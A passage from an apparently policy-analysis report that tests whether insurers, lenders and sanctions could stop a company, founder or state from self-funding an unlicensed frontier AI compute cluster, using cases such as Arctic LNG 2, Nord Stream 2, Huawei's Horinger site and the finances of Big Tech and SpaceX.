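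The result depends on the failure rate. If 5% of launches failed, expected losses would equal the premium and insurance would look like a bargain, though insurers who knew the true rate would charge more. A shared design fault would also cause a self-insured owner heavy losses. Losing one launch would cost SpaceX less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

A ban on insuring SpaceX's satellites would change almost nothing, because SpaceX doesn't buy that insurance. One of the four conditions for enforcement through insurers, demand for cover, is therefore missing.

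### Startups that borrow

A startup with only a few satellites cannot count on its losses staying close to the average. Suppose it borrows to pay for four launches worth $128 million each. At the same 2% failure rate, there is about an 8% chance that at least one fails. A single failure would destroy a quarter of the lenders' collateral and a quarter of the income meant to repay them, and the startup may have no money for another launch.

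Banks often require insurance before they finance geostationary satellites, which Scott and Sahraee give as a reason owners almost always insure them. According to Claims Journal, orbital data centers will probably have trouble borrowing without insurance. Demand for insurance is small so far because investors who buy shares in a young company accept that they may lose everything. David Wade, an underwriter at Atrium, told Reuters that startups would not need much insurance until they began to expand with borrowed money.

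A startup could offer lenders a rich company's guarantee instead of insurance, as Fluidstack did with Google's. Without one, it would depend on satellite insurers. A handful of European firms dominate that market, according to The Space Review, so an order from Britain and the European Union could remove much of the world's satellite cover.

Governments would rarely need to give that order. Even a legal startup that wanted to borrow money for a gigawatt of computers in orbit would be trying to insure $35 billion of similar satellites in a market with less than $1 billion of capacity. It would also have to buy launches, and Forethought believes that only SpaceX is close to having a rocket that is cheap and large enough. The US government could forbid SpaceX to carry the satellites, which would stop the project even if it had insurance.

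### Liability cover that the law requires

States commonly require liability cover for launches, whether or not a lender does. Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss a launch is likely to cause other people and bases the required cover on that figure, up to $500 million. SpaceNexus' *Space Insurance* estimates the usual range at $100–500 million per launch. British law allows the government to require similar insurance as a condition of a license to launch or operate a satellite.

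Governments insist on this partly to protect themselves. Under a 1972 treaty, the state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground in another country, even if nobody was careless.

The insurance requirement also applies to SpaceX, but American law accepts other proof that a company could pay, so a rich company may not need an insurer. Putting a gigawatt in orbit would require officials to accept such proof about 274 times, a much more frequent check than the owner of a data center on land faces. But officials who can reject an insurance certificate can also refuse the launch license, so the certificate adds little to the launching state's existing power.

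A permissive state could attract launches by dropping the insurance requirement. But if a rocket came down on a foreign city, the state would still owe damages under the treaty, even if the launch company couldn't pay. A small country might decide that hosting a launch pad isn't worth that risk.

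## Large projects built under sanctions, from Arctic LNG 2 to Huawei's data center

Russia could replace Western insurers and shipowners one old tanker at a time, but a frontier cluster is a single project that needs lenders, builders, equipment and customers together. Four very large projects have each lost several of these at once: three Russian gas projects and Huawei's data center at Horinger. They are a stricter test than the tankers of premise 4, that the substitutes for regulated institutions are too small or too expensive.

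### The plan for Arctic LNG 2

Arctic LNG 2 is a plant on the Gydan Peninsula in northern Siberia that cools natural gas into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Novatek, Russia's largest private gas company, planned three production lines, known as trains, with a combined output of 19.8 million metric tons of liquefied natural gas (LNG) a year. Gas Processing News' *International lenders back $9.5 billion financing for Russia's Arctic LNG 2* (2020) reported a budget of $21 billion, with the plant expected to open in 2023 and reach full capacity in 2026.

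Novatek owned 60%. France's TotalEnergies, the Chinese state companies CNPC and CNOOC, and a Japanese consortium each owned 10%. On November 30, 2021, less than three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the project company announced the last of its loan agreements. Together they allowed it to borrow about half of its budget for up to 15 years, as PortNews' *Arctic LNG 2 signs loan agreements with international banks* reports:

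| Lenders | Maximum loan |
|---|---|
| Russian banks | €4.5 billion |
| Chinese financial institutions, including two state banks | €2.5 billion |
| Lenders from OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies | €2.5 billion |

Governments backed much of the foreign financing from the start. JBIC, Japan's state bank for overseas investment, agreed to lend up to €1.71 billion of the OECD share, according to its *Project Financing for Arctic LNG 2 Project in Gydan Peninsula, Russia* (2021). The project company also bought insurance on its Chinese loans from Sinosure, China's state export insurer, according to AidData's *China Eximbank and CDB provide EUR 2.5 billion of debt financing*.

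### Losing the builders, then the partners

Arctic LNG 2 first lost its main contractors, Technip Energies of France and Saipem of Italy, which stopped work and withdrew after the European Union restricted exports of LNG technology to Russia in April 2022. A Russian company and a new company in the United Arab Emirates replaced them, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Arctic LNG 2 Terminal*. Chinese shipyards making the plant's large prefabricated modules stopped work for eight months. The Japanese state bank froze its loan to the project, according to GOGEL's *Yamal LNG and Arctic LNG 2*.

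Novatek could carry on because it already had much of the plant. AidData reports that by the end of September 2021 the owners had financed about 52% of the planned spending, and that the first liquefaction train was roughly 69% complete.

The United States sanctioned the project itself on November 2, 2023, and gave companies until January 31, 2024 to end their dealings with it (Mind.ua's *France's TotalEnergies has declared force majeure*). By late December all the foreign shareholders had reportedly declared force majeure, which excuses a company from a contract because of events outside its control. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Foreign shareholders freeze participation in Russia's Arctic LNG 2* (2023), which relays a Russian newspaper's unnamed government sources, includes even the Chinese state-owned companies CNPC and CNOOC among them. Novatek would have to finance the project alone and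 might lose its long-term sales contracts, according to AOG Digital's *Foreign Shareholders Suspend Participation in Russia's Arctic LNG 2 Project*.

### A year without a customer

Novatek finished the first train anyway and began loading ships in August 2024. The United States sanctioned several of those ships the same month, and no foreign terminal would take the gas. Novatek stopped loading in October because it could not find buyers, and it showed signs of restarting only the following June, according to S&P Global. By late August 2025 it had loaded 13 cargoes and delivered none abroad. The shipping news site gCaptain reported that nearly a million tons of LNG sat on ships and storage barges.

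On August 28, 2025, the tanker *Arctic Mulan* docked at Beihai in southern China with Novatek's first foreign delivery from Arctic LNG 2, although US sanctions were still in place. gCaptain suggested that Beijing might have grown more confident that it could protect its companies, or that Washington's position was softening. Tatiana Mitrova of Columbia University told S&P Global (2026) that after nearly a year of uninterrupted deliveries, it was reasonable to conclude that the Trump administration did not want to increase pressure on the project.

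The threat of secondary sanctions thus kept Chinese buyers away for about a year, until they stopped expecting Washington to carry it out. A year's delay was expensive for Novatek, but its unsold gas could stay in the ground and remain useful. A cluster that stood idle for its first year would lose its most profitable year and fall well behind the largest sites.

### One buyer at a discount

By August 2026 Novatek had shipped 2.3 million tons of LNG to Beihai that year in 31 cargoes, according to The Barents Observer's *Expanding Russian tanker fleet exports more Arctic LNG to China* (2026). Between June and November it shipped 1.54 million tons from the plant along the eastern half of the Northern Sea Route, up from 0.87 million a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *По Севморпути в Азию за июнь—ноябрь отправили 4,45 млн тонн СПГ* (2026).

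In early July, Beihai was still the only port known to accept the gas. China was preparing a second terminal, according to Reuters' *China Lines Up Second LNG Terminal for Sanctioned Russian Cargoes, Sources Say* (2026). *China keeps Arctic LNG 2 alive* (2026), by the Norwegian environmental foundation Bellona, places the second terminal in Longkou and puts its capacity at 5 million tons a year. Both terminals belong to the state company PipeChina. Bellona estimates that China pays 30–40% less than the market price for the gas.

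By a rough calculation, Novatek clearly lost less from the discount than from running the plant below capacity. At the benchmark price for northeast Asia in early July, about $860 a ton, 2.3 million tons would be worth about $2 billion, so a discount of 30–40% cost Novatek $600–800 million over less than eight months. At full capacity the plant would have made more than 12 million tons in that time, and the missing 10 million tons would have been worth nearly $9 billion at the same price. The $9 billion is an upper limit, because Novatek never planned to run at full capacity for all of 2026 and so much extra gas would have lowered the price.

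### Ships and power modules

Novatek exports so little partly because it lacks ships. LNG carriers need icebreaking hulls to reach the plant from November to June, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Western sanctions on icebreakers stall Russia’s Arctic LNG expansion*. The usual standard is Arc7, a Russian ice class. In early January 2026, the *Christophe de Margerie* was the only operating ship in Russia's sanctioned LNG fleet that could get through the ice all year (Bloomberg, *Russia Keeps Sanctioned Arctic LNG Exports Alive With Icebreaker*, 2026).

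Ordinary gas carriers were easier to find than icebreaking ones. The fleet serving Arctic LNG 2 grew from nine carriers, in an earlier count by gCaptain, to at least 18 in August 2026. The most recently bought ships are about 20 years old. Most of the fleet cannot reach the plant in winter, so the few icebreaking carriers have to take the gas to floating storage in waters the other ships can reach. Arctida concludes that these changes to the shipping chain reduce the project's profits.

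New icebreaking carriers have come slowly. Russia's Zvezda shipyard delivered the *Aleksey Kosygin* in December 2025, and the *Konstantin Posiet* picked up its first cargo in August 2026 (Staalesen (2026), in *New Arctic carrier picks up first batch of sanctioned LNG*). The second ship was more than two years late, and Bellona believes it is probably the last carrier whose critical foreign parts reached Russia before the sanctions. Of the Zvezda ships, only these two have the French membrane system that holds the LNG, and a Russian replacement is largely unproven. The Barents Observer reports that Novatek expects two more carriers in 2026 or 2027, but Bellona thinks Zvezda is unlikely to finish its remaining ships on time.

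The second train did not have enough electricity. It was planned to have four power modules with a combined capacity of 482 megawatts, but only two reached the site in 2024. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned the Chinese yard that had built them. *China Sends Key Arctic LNG 2 Modules to Russia* (Humpert, 2026) reports that the other two left China only in September 2026. Until they arrived, the second train could run at only about half capacity. A frontier cluster that had to generate its own power would need more than twice the combined capacity of these four modules.

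The third train is the best guide to what happens when an owner has to buy most of the equipment after partners leave. In July 2026, satellite pictures showed two of its modules at Novatek's construction yard but almost no building work. Humpert (2026), in *Arctic LNG 2 Train 3 Modules Offloaded at Novatek Yard*, reports that at least seven more were still in China, some of them unfinished. The first train, which was mostly complete when Western firms left, works. The second partly works, and the third exists only as unassembled modules.

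TotalEnergies kept its 10% stake in Arctic LNG 2 through all this, until it transferred the stake to a Novatek subsidiary in August 2026 (Debbarma, 2026, *TotalEnergies exits Arctic LNG 2 with 10% stake sale to NordLine*). It still has an indirect interest through its shareholding in Novatek, according to Kolodyazhnyy.

### How China financed Yamal LNG

Novatek had already built a similar plant under much weaker sanctions. Yamal LNG, on the other side of the same gulf, was under construction when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States cut Novatek off from long-term American loans. The French bank advising on the project's financing withdrew. MarineLink's *Yamal LNG Project Received €780 Mln in Chinese Loans in July* (2016) describes the project's future as in jeopardy until Chinese banks provided loans.

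Novatek and its partners replaced the Western money from three places:

1. The Russian government put in 150 billion rubles, about €2.1 billion, from its National Wealth Fund.
2. China's Silk Road Fund, a state investment fund, bought 9.9% of the project for €1.087 billion (Novatek (2016)). It also lent the project €730 million.
3. In April 2016 two Chinese state banks agreed to lend €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion yuan, together worth over $12 billion.

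The two banks' euro loans were not very expensive. AidData's *Silk Road Fund provides EUR 730 million loan* lists their interest rate as 3.3 percentage points above the European benchmark rate until the plant was complete. In August 2026, Lambda paid a similar margin over a different benchmark for a loan backed by an investment-grade customer. China also got a share of the project, and CNPC got a contract to buy 3 million tons of gas a year for 20 years.

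The search for money caused little delay. When the banks signed, the first train was 65% complete and the project's director said it was on schedule, according to NS Energy. Novatek loaded the first ship in December 2017 and opened the third train less than a year later. Estimates of the total cost range from NS Energy's $27 billion to AidData's $36 billion, so even the lower estimate is over half the price of a frontier cluster.

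Yamal LNG and Arctic LNG 2 shared a main owner, Novatek, and two Chinese state banks as lenders, and both had to deal with Arctic ice. But the 2014 sanctions, which applied while Yamal LNG was being built, restricted Novatek's borrowing and left its contractors free to work. French and Japanese engineers built the plant, and a South Korean shipyard built 15 icebreaking carriers for it. At Arctic LNG 2, governments also targeted the technology, the ships and the buyers. The comparison suggests that a project with China's support can replace Western money within about two years, but that specialized equipment takes much longer to replace.

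### Nord Stream 2

The contractor laying the Nord Stream 2 pipeline stopped work in December 2019 under threat of sanctions. By then the owners had spent most of the money, and only about 6% of the pipe was left to lay. Five European energy companies had agreed to lend up to half of the €9.5 billion cost, and Gazprom was to provide the rest. The 21-month delay therefore came from having to replace the ships rather than the lenders.

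Congress tried again at the start of 2021 with sanctions on companies that insured or certified the work. Zurich was among the insurers that withdrew, and the Norwegian certification company DNV stopped checking the pipeline against safety standards. Gazprom finished the pipeline without them. By then the Biden administration had decided not to sanction the pipeline's owner, to avoid a quarrel with Germany.

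Germany then stopped the project by suspending the pipeline's approval on February 22, 2022, two days before the invasion. An explosion that September ruptured one of its two lines, and Nord Stream 2 has never delivered gas commercially. Contractors and insurers had delayed the pipeline, but the customer's government could refuse to let it open. A data haven that hoped to rent computing to German or American companies could be blocked in the same way, but an owner who wanted a model for private use would not depend on such customers.

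### What the United States restricts at Huawei

Horinger is the closest precedent for a frontier cluster because it is an AI data center, and its owner has been under American restrictions since before construction started. But the restrictions on Huawei differ from those on Arctic LNG 2:

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Entity List, 2019 | Suppliers need a license to send Huawei American goods and technology |
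| Foreign-made chip rule, 2020 | Factories abroad that use American tools or software need a license to make chips for Huawei |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list, 2021 | Americans may not buy or sell Huawei's publicly traded securities, mainly its bonds |
| Controls on China, from 2022 | Chinese companies cannot freely buy advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory |

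All but the third are export controls. Huawei does not appear to be under blocking sanctions, so American banks don't have to freeze its money. Foreign banks don't risk secondary sanctions just for lending to it. Horinger is therefore weak evidence about whether a blacklisted developer could pay for a cluster, but much better evidence about what a well-funded owner can buy when hardware is restricted.

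In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere in the world, could be breaking American export rules. Few people in China need to worry about this, but a bank, cloud company or data haven in a third country that chose Huawei chips might.

### How Huawei could pay for Horinger

Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates how the site has grown since then and how it will grow next:

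| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost | Share of Colossus 2's current capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW | $1.6 billion | 1% |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW | $3.3 billion | 3% |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | 5.5% |
| Late December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 216 MW | $8.2 billion | 7% |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW | $13.3 billion | 10% |

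How Huawei paid for the site is unclear, but it probably did not need a project lender. In 2024 it reported revenue of about 862 billion yuan ($118 billion) and a profit of about 63 billion yuan ($9 billion). The site's estimated cost of $6.4 billion, spread over the nearly three years since construction began, is a little over $2 billion a year, or about a quarter of the 2024 profit. Huawei also designs the chips, so it doesn't pay another company's markup on them. The estimate is close to what Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt would give, and Huawei's actual spending could be quite different.

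### Why more money would not make it much bigger

Huawei's chips limit the size of Horinger far more than its budget does. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Without it, a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with memory from these sources:

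| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left in Huawei's stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together, these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship this year. Even if Huawei sent them all to Horinger, a year's production would fall about 40% short of Colossus 2's computing power.

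Spending more would not help Chinese companies much soon. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. The memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much computing as Nvidia. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes the gap mainly to China's shortage of chips rather than a lack of money. McGuire was arguing for keeping the export controls, but Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output is similar to McGuire's.

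Horinger's current chips, Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, also depend on the foreign supplies that the controls were meant to stop. A teardown of the 910C found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign parts to run out this year. The site's reliance on stockpiled parts resembles that of the *Konstantin Posiet*, which Zvezda completed with parts that had arrived in time.

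The next building at Horinger will show how well Huawei does without them. Epoch AI's projection implies about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt for it, compared with about 480 for the earlier buildings. Huawei would pay for more power and space and get less computing.

Even the present figures may overstate what the site can do, because H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated performance. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is improving as more Chinese labs use it, so this disadvantage could shrink.

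The limit could also loosen if China produces more memory or Washington relaxes its own controls. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for at least eight copies of today's Colossus 2. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but a government worried about a fixed amount of computing power would have to assume China could supply it. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China. McGuire estimated that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

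### What a private builder would lack

These cases overstate how easily an owner could start from nothing. All three gas projects were under way before the sanctions that hurt them, and Arctic LNG 2's third train, which had the most equipment left to buy, is the one that stalled. Huawei started its Horinger data center under export controls, but it had its own chip designs and a large stockpile.

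The comparison with gas also understates some of a cluster's advantages. Novatek needed a port that would accept its gas, which it found in Beihai, and icebreaking ships to get it there. The owner of a cluster can send a finished model over an ordinary internet connection, and an owner who is also the only user doesn't need an outside buyer. But gas from a sanctioned plant is the same as any other gas, so a large enough discount will attract a buyer willing to take the risk. A company that rents out unlicensed computing has to persuade customers to trust it with their data and accept the legal risk, and a discount may not be enough to do that.

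State support is the largest difference between these projects and a privately built cluster. Novatek is the closest comparison because it is a private company, but it relied on Russia's wealth fund and Chinese state banks to build Yamal LNG, and on a Chinese state company's terminal to sell gas from Arctic LNG 2. Filip Rudnik, an analyst at the Polish think tank OSW, told S&P Global that the plant would presumably have no customers if China were unwilling to import those cargoes. Russia and China also protect projects on their territory, where no foreign court can send officers to seize the plant on the Gydan Peninsula or the chips in Inner Mongolia.

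A private owner in a small permissive state would have no such protector and would still need chips. Nvidia's chips need American permission wherever Washington requires it, and Huawei cannot meet demand in China. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran a large cluster of AI chips in any data center outside China. Beijing could decide to send chips to the private owner, as it decided to let the *Arctic Mulan* dock, but the cluster would then have a state behind it. None of these four projects is a precedent for a private cluster that no large state wants.

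## Who could pay for a frontier cluster without outside capital

A private owner whom no large state supports could still avoid every lender by self-funding, which means paying from one's own cash, income or saleable assets. Premise 1 is that almost nobody has enough money to do this, and premise 5 is that those who do have too much within regulators' reach to risk it. Three questions test both premises:

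1. Does the candidate have enough? A new cluster costs about $50 billion. An owner who keeps replacing the hardware also faces a yearly cost of $7–13 billion in Epoch AI's model, depending on how long the chips last.
2. Can the candidate turn its wealth into cash? Chip suppliers don't accept shares in a rocket company.
3. How much of that wealth could regulators freeze, fine or shut down? Here the regulators are the United States and its allies, whose rules the owner wants to escape.

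### The largest technology companies

Microsoft's operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in after paying its bills, was $58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would buy a frontier cluster, and two weeks' worth would cover a typical yearly bill for one. Quartz (2026) reported that five companies each expected to open a gigawatt site this year.

But these companies have already committed most of their money. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their capital spending. Since early 2023 their capital spending had grown by about 70% a year and their cash flow by about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This estimate ranged from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on where Epoch AI started its cash flow trend line.

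The forecast was about right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and brought in $542.9 billion from operations. Their capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. The table shows the third quarter for the four largest spenders. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

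| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |

Amazon's spending figure comes from Fitzgerald and includes some leased equipment. The free cash flow figures are from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The four companies' combined free cash flow was negative $26 billion in one quarter, and Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied. That quarter may not be representative, because Alphabet had just paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and was building up stocks of its TPU chips to sell. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' free cash flow over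 the previous 12 months at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

The companies have covered the gap partly by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over nine months, but further cuts would save little. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter, and in late October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Oracle is the weakest of the five because it was already spending more than it brought in by June and, according to The Decoder, lacks the others' large cash reserves.

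The gap will probably widen. According to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026), the five companies' capital spending will rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow will rise by roughly $340 billion. S&P Global Ratings expects them and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow this year and next, and to recover only around 2029. Alphabet alone has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years.

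Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could each still pay for one more cluster. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year, so it could free up $50 billion by delaying less than a quarter of that spending. Premise 1 is therefore false for these four companies, and the argument has to rely on premise 5.

Premise 5 is very strong for companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. Their offices, data centers, executives and best customers are mostly in countries that would write or support the AI rules, and Microsoft has $677 billion in signed contracts that it has yet to fulfill. Investors could punish these companies even before a regulator did. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on October 29 after disappointing results, a loss of nearly $500 billion, or about ten times the price of a frontier cluster. A company in that position would do better to lobby against a license requirement than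 to evade it.

### SpaceX after its share sale

SpaceX, whose AI business owns Colossus 2, had $24.7 billion in cash at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). That was about half the price of a frontier cluster. In June 2026 it raised about $85 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. It also sold $25 billion of bonds, and by August it had about $100 billion in cash, Fortune (2026) reported.

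SpaceX's debt grew from $29.1 billion at the end of March (Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*) to $38.0 billion at the end of September, when the company held $89.9 billion in cash and short-term securities (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026)). It could repay all of that debt and still buy a cluster with the remaining $51.9 billion.

SpaceX's AI business has used up cash quickly. In 2025 SpaceX lost $4.9 billion, and its only profitable unit was Starlink, its satellite internet service (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*). In the second quarter of 2026, the AI unit alone lost $1.26 billion before interest and taxes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the third quarter, AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, and SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*,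 2026). But the AI unit's capital spending that quarter was $16.4 billion, more than twice its revenue (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

SpaceX expects to spend $35–40 billion on capital projects in the fourth quarter. At that pace, and without other income, it would use up its $89.9 billion in about seven months. In October it was reportedly negotiating for a special purpose vehicle to borrow another $40 billion for Nvidia chips. SpaceX could therefore pay for an ungoverned cluster without outside capital only by slowing down its lawful ones.

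The share sale also weakens the argument for control through finance. Investors gave SpaceX the money for general purposes. They can sell their shares, but they cannot make the company return the cash. A builder who raises money before announcing an unlicensed project therefore doesn't need those investors' approval later.

SpaceX still depends heavily on the US government and on companies that obey it. The company needs launch permits, and Moneywise reports that about a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from federal agencies. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, which would be about half of the third-quarter revenue of SpaceX's AI unit. An analyst whom Gerut quotes expects SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, which would give lenders a great deal of influence. Insurers would have less, because SpaceX doesn't insure its satellites.

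### How Brazil collected X's fines from Starlink

In 2024 Brazil's supreme court made Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, pay fines owed by X, Elon Musk's social network, without seizing any satellites. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that the court had ordered X to suspend several accounts and that Musk said publicly he would defy the order. X did not pay its fines and removed its legal representatives from the country. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then had X blocked and froze Starlink's assets in Brazil to collect the money, although SpaceX did not yet own X.

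Starlink appealed, arguing that it had no part in the case against X, but another judge rejected the appeal, according to Fortune (2024). Starlink had also told the telecommunications regulator informally that it would not block X for its own customers. It complied within about a week of the freeze, which it still called illegal (Fortune (2024)).

The court treated X and Starlink as a "de facto economic group" and held each liable for the other's fines, according to Digital Policy Alert. Citibank and Itaú transferred 18.35 million reais ($3.3 million) to the government on the court's orders. Saudi Gazette reports that about $2 million of this came from Starlink. The court unfroze the accounts the next day because the transfer covered all the fines (Reuters' *Brazil top court lifts Starlink, X bank account freeze* (2024)).

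A court that followed the Brazilian court's reasoning could collect an ungoverned cluster's fines from its owner's other businesses, even if a separate company owned the cluster and operated it in orbit. Courts in many countries respect the separation between companies more strictly, so governments there might need to pass a new law first.

Brazil could freeze Starlink's money only because the company had customers and bank accounts there. Starlink also needed a Brazilian license, which the government could have threatened to revoke, so the freeze may not have been the only reason it gave in. If a cluster served no Brazilians, the court would have had nothing to freeze.

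### Fortunes made of shares

A few founders own enough on paper to buy several clusters, but they hold most of it as shares in their own companies. A large sale lowers the price, and tax takes part of the proceeds. To end up with cash *C*, an owner has to sell shares worth

*S* = *C* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *t*))

at the original price, where *d* is the average discount caused by the sale and *t* is the tax rate. The top federal tax rate on such gains in the United States is about 24%, and a founder's shares usually cost almost nothing, so nearly the whole sum is taxable. With an illustrative discount of 15%, raising $50 billion takes $77 billion of shares. An owner who started with $300 billion would have $223 billion left at the old price, and would lose another $33 billion if the price stayed 15% lower.

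In 2022, Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) for $44 billion, which is probably the closest any individual has come to paying the price of a frontier cluster. He sold more than $22 billion of Tesla shares that year. Banks and other investors supplied about $20 billion, so even one of the world's richest people did not pay alone. Tesla's shares lost about 65% of their value that year, though rising interest rates and worries about demand for its cars contributed as well as his sales.

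SpaceX's shares would be hard to sell quickly, too. Musk cannot sell any until 2027 under an agreement made before the June share sale. In August, Fortune expected early investors to push the price down once they could sell roughly 900 million shares later in the year. Gerut's figures imply an October price of about $146. At that price, a $77 billion sale would require selling about 530 million shares, more than half the number Fortune expected to become available.

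A founder can borrow against shares instead of selling them, which postpones the tax and preserves the founder's votes. But if a bank lent only a quarter of the shares' value, borrowing $50 billion would require pledging $200 billion in shares. If the price then fell, the bank could demand more shares or sell the ones it held. SpaceX lost more than $1 trillion of market value between its June peak and early August, according to Tunguz. Borrowing would also involve a regulated lender, which self-funding is supposed to avoid.

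A court can freeze shares in American companies, because brokers and depositories in the United States hold the records. Founders who run public companies also have to report sales of their shares within two business days, so the government would learn about $77 billion of sales long before the last chips arrived. It wouldn't know what the money was for, and a founder could give many innocent reasons for selling. A $3 billion cluster would attract much less notice, and hundreds of people could pay for one.

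### What states could spend

The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so a $50 billion cluster would cost less than three days' spending. The government wouldn't need to borrow against the cluster, because investors lend to the government as a whole. Congress would have to approve the money, but the government could exempt its own cluster from needing a license, and no outside regulator could stop it from paying.

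China also has enough money, with foreign currency reserves of over $3 trillion, about 60 times the price of a cluster. Construction costs about $6 million per megawatt there, compared with $10 million in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* That would save $4 billion on a gigawatt site. The US government could freeze some of China's dollar reserves, which include roughly $700 billion of US government bonds, but that would alarm the other countries that lend to it. Huawei's experience at Horinger suggests that a shortage of chips limits China much more than a shortage of money.

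Russia has less money available. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in 2022, enough to pay for six clusters. Its National Wealth Fund had about $50 billion in liquid assets at the start of 2026, mostly yuan and gold, but the government also needs that money to cover wartime budget deficits. Russia could pay for one cluster by emptying the fund, or more slowly from oil income. It makes no suitable chips, however, so China would have to sell them to Russia or allow somebody else to.

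A cluster would cost a mid-sized state such as France roughly three quarters of its yearly defense budget, which is a lot but possible for a project the government considered vital. France runs a large deficit, so in practice it would borrow the money by selling government bonds. France also has enough electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about half of France's generating capacity, so one gigawatt is less than 2%. According to the same article, France, Japan and Britain should each be able to build a few gigawatt-scale sites.

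The French government would find it easier to fund a frontier cluster than to defy its allies. European Union law binds it, France's large banks need dollar accounts in New York, and the cluster would need chips designed in the United States. France could probably build a cluster despite US objections, but only if the United States still let it buy the chips.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Enough for a $50 billion cluster? | Can it become cash? | Wealth within regulators' reach |
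|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, from one quarter's operating cash flow | Easily | Nearly all |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | Yes, if they delay other projects | Yes, from income or reserves | Nearly all |
| Oracle | Only with new borrowing | With difficulty | Nearly all |
| SpaceX | Yes, almost twice over | Mostly cash already | Nearly all, including launch permits |
| Founder with $300 billion in shares | Yes, on paper | Slowly, by selling about $77 billion of shares | Nearly all until sold |
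| United States | Yes | Yes, if Congress agrees | None without its own consent |
| China | Yes | Yes | Dollar reserves and large banks' dollar business |
| Russia | Barely | Yes, from yuan, gold and oil income | Mostly frozen already |
| France | Yes, by borrowing | Yes, by selling bonds | Banks' dollar business and foreign assets |

The table shows that at least five companies, a handful of founders and several governments could pay for a frontier cluster themselves, which contradicts premise 1 if "almost nobody" means too few to matter. Premise 5 holds for the companies as long as their managers want to protect the business, but it is much less certain for founders and governments.

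### Owners who would accept the loss

A founder with voting control doesn't need to persuade other shareholders. SpaceX has two classes of shares, and each Class B share carries ten votes. By the company's October count, Class B makes up 39% of the shares but 87% of the votes. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) states that Musk could decide any matter that needed shareholders' approval, including the election of the board. Meta is creating a new class of shares to raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

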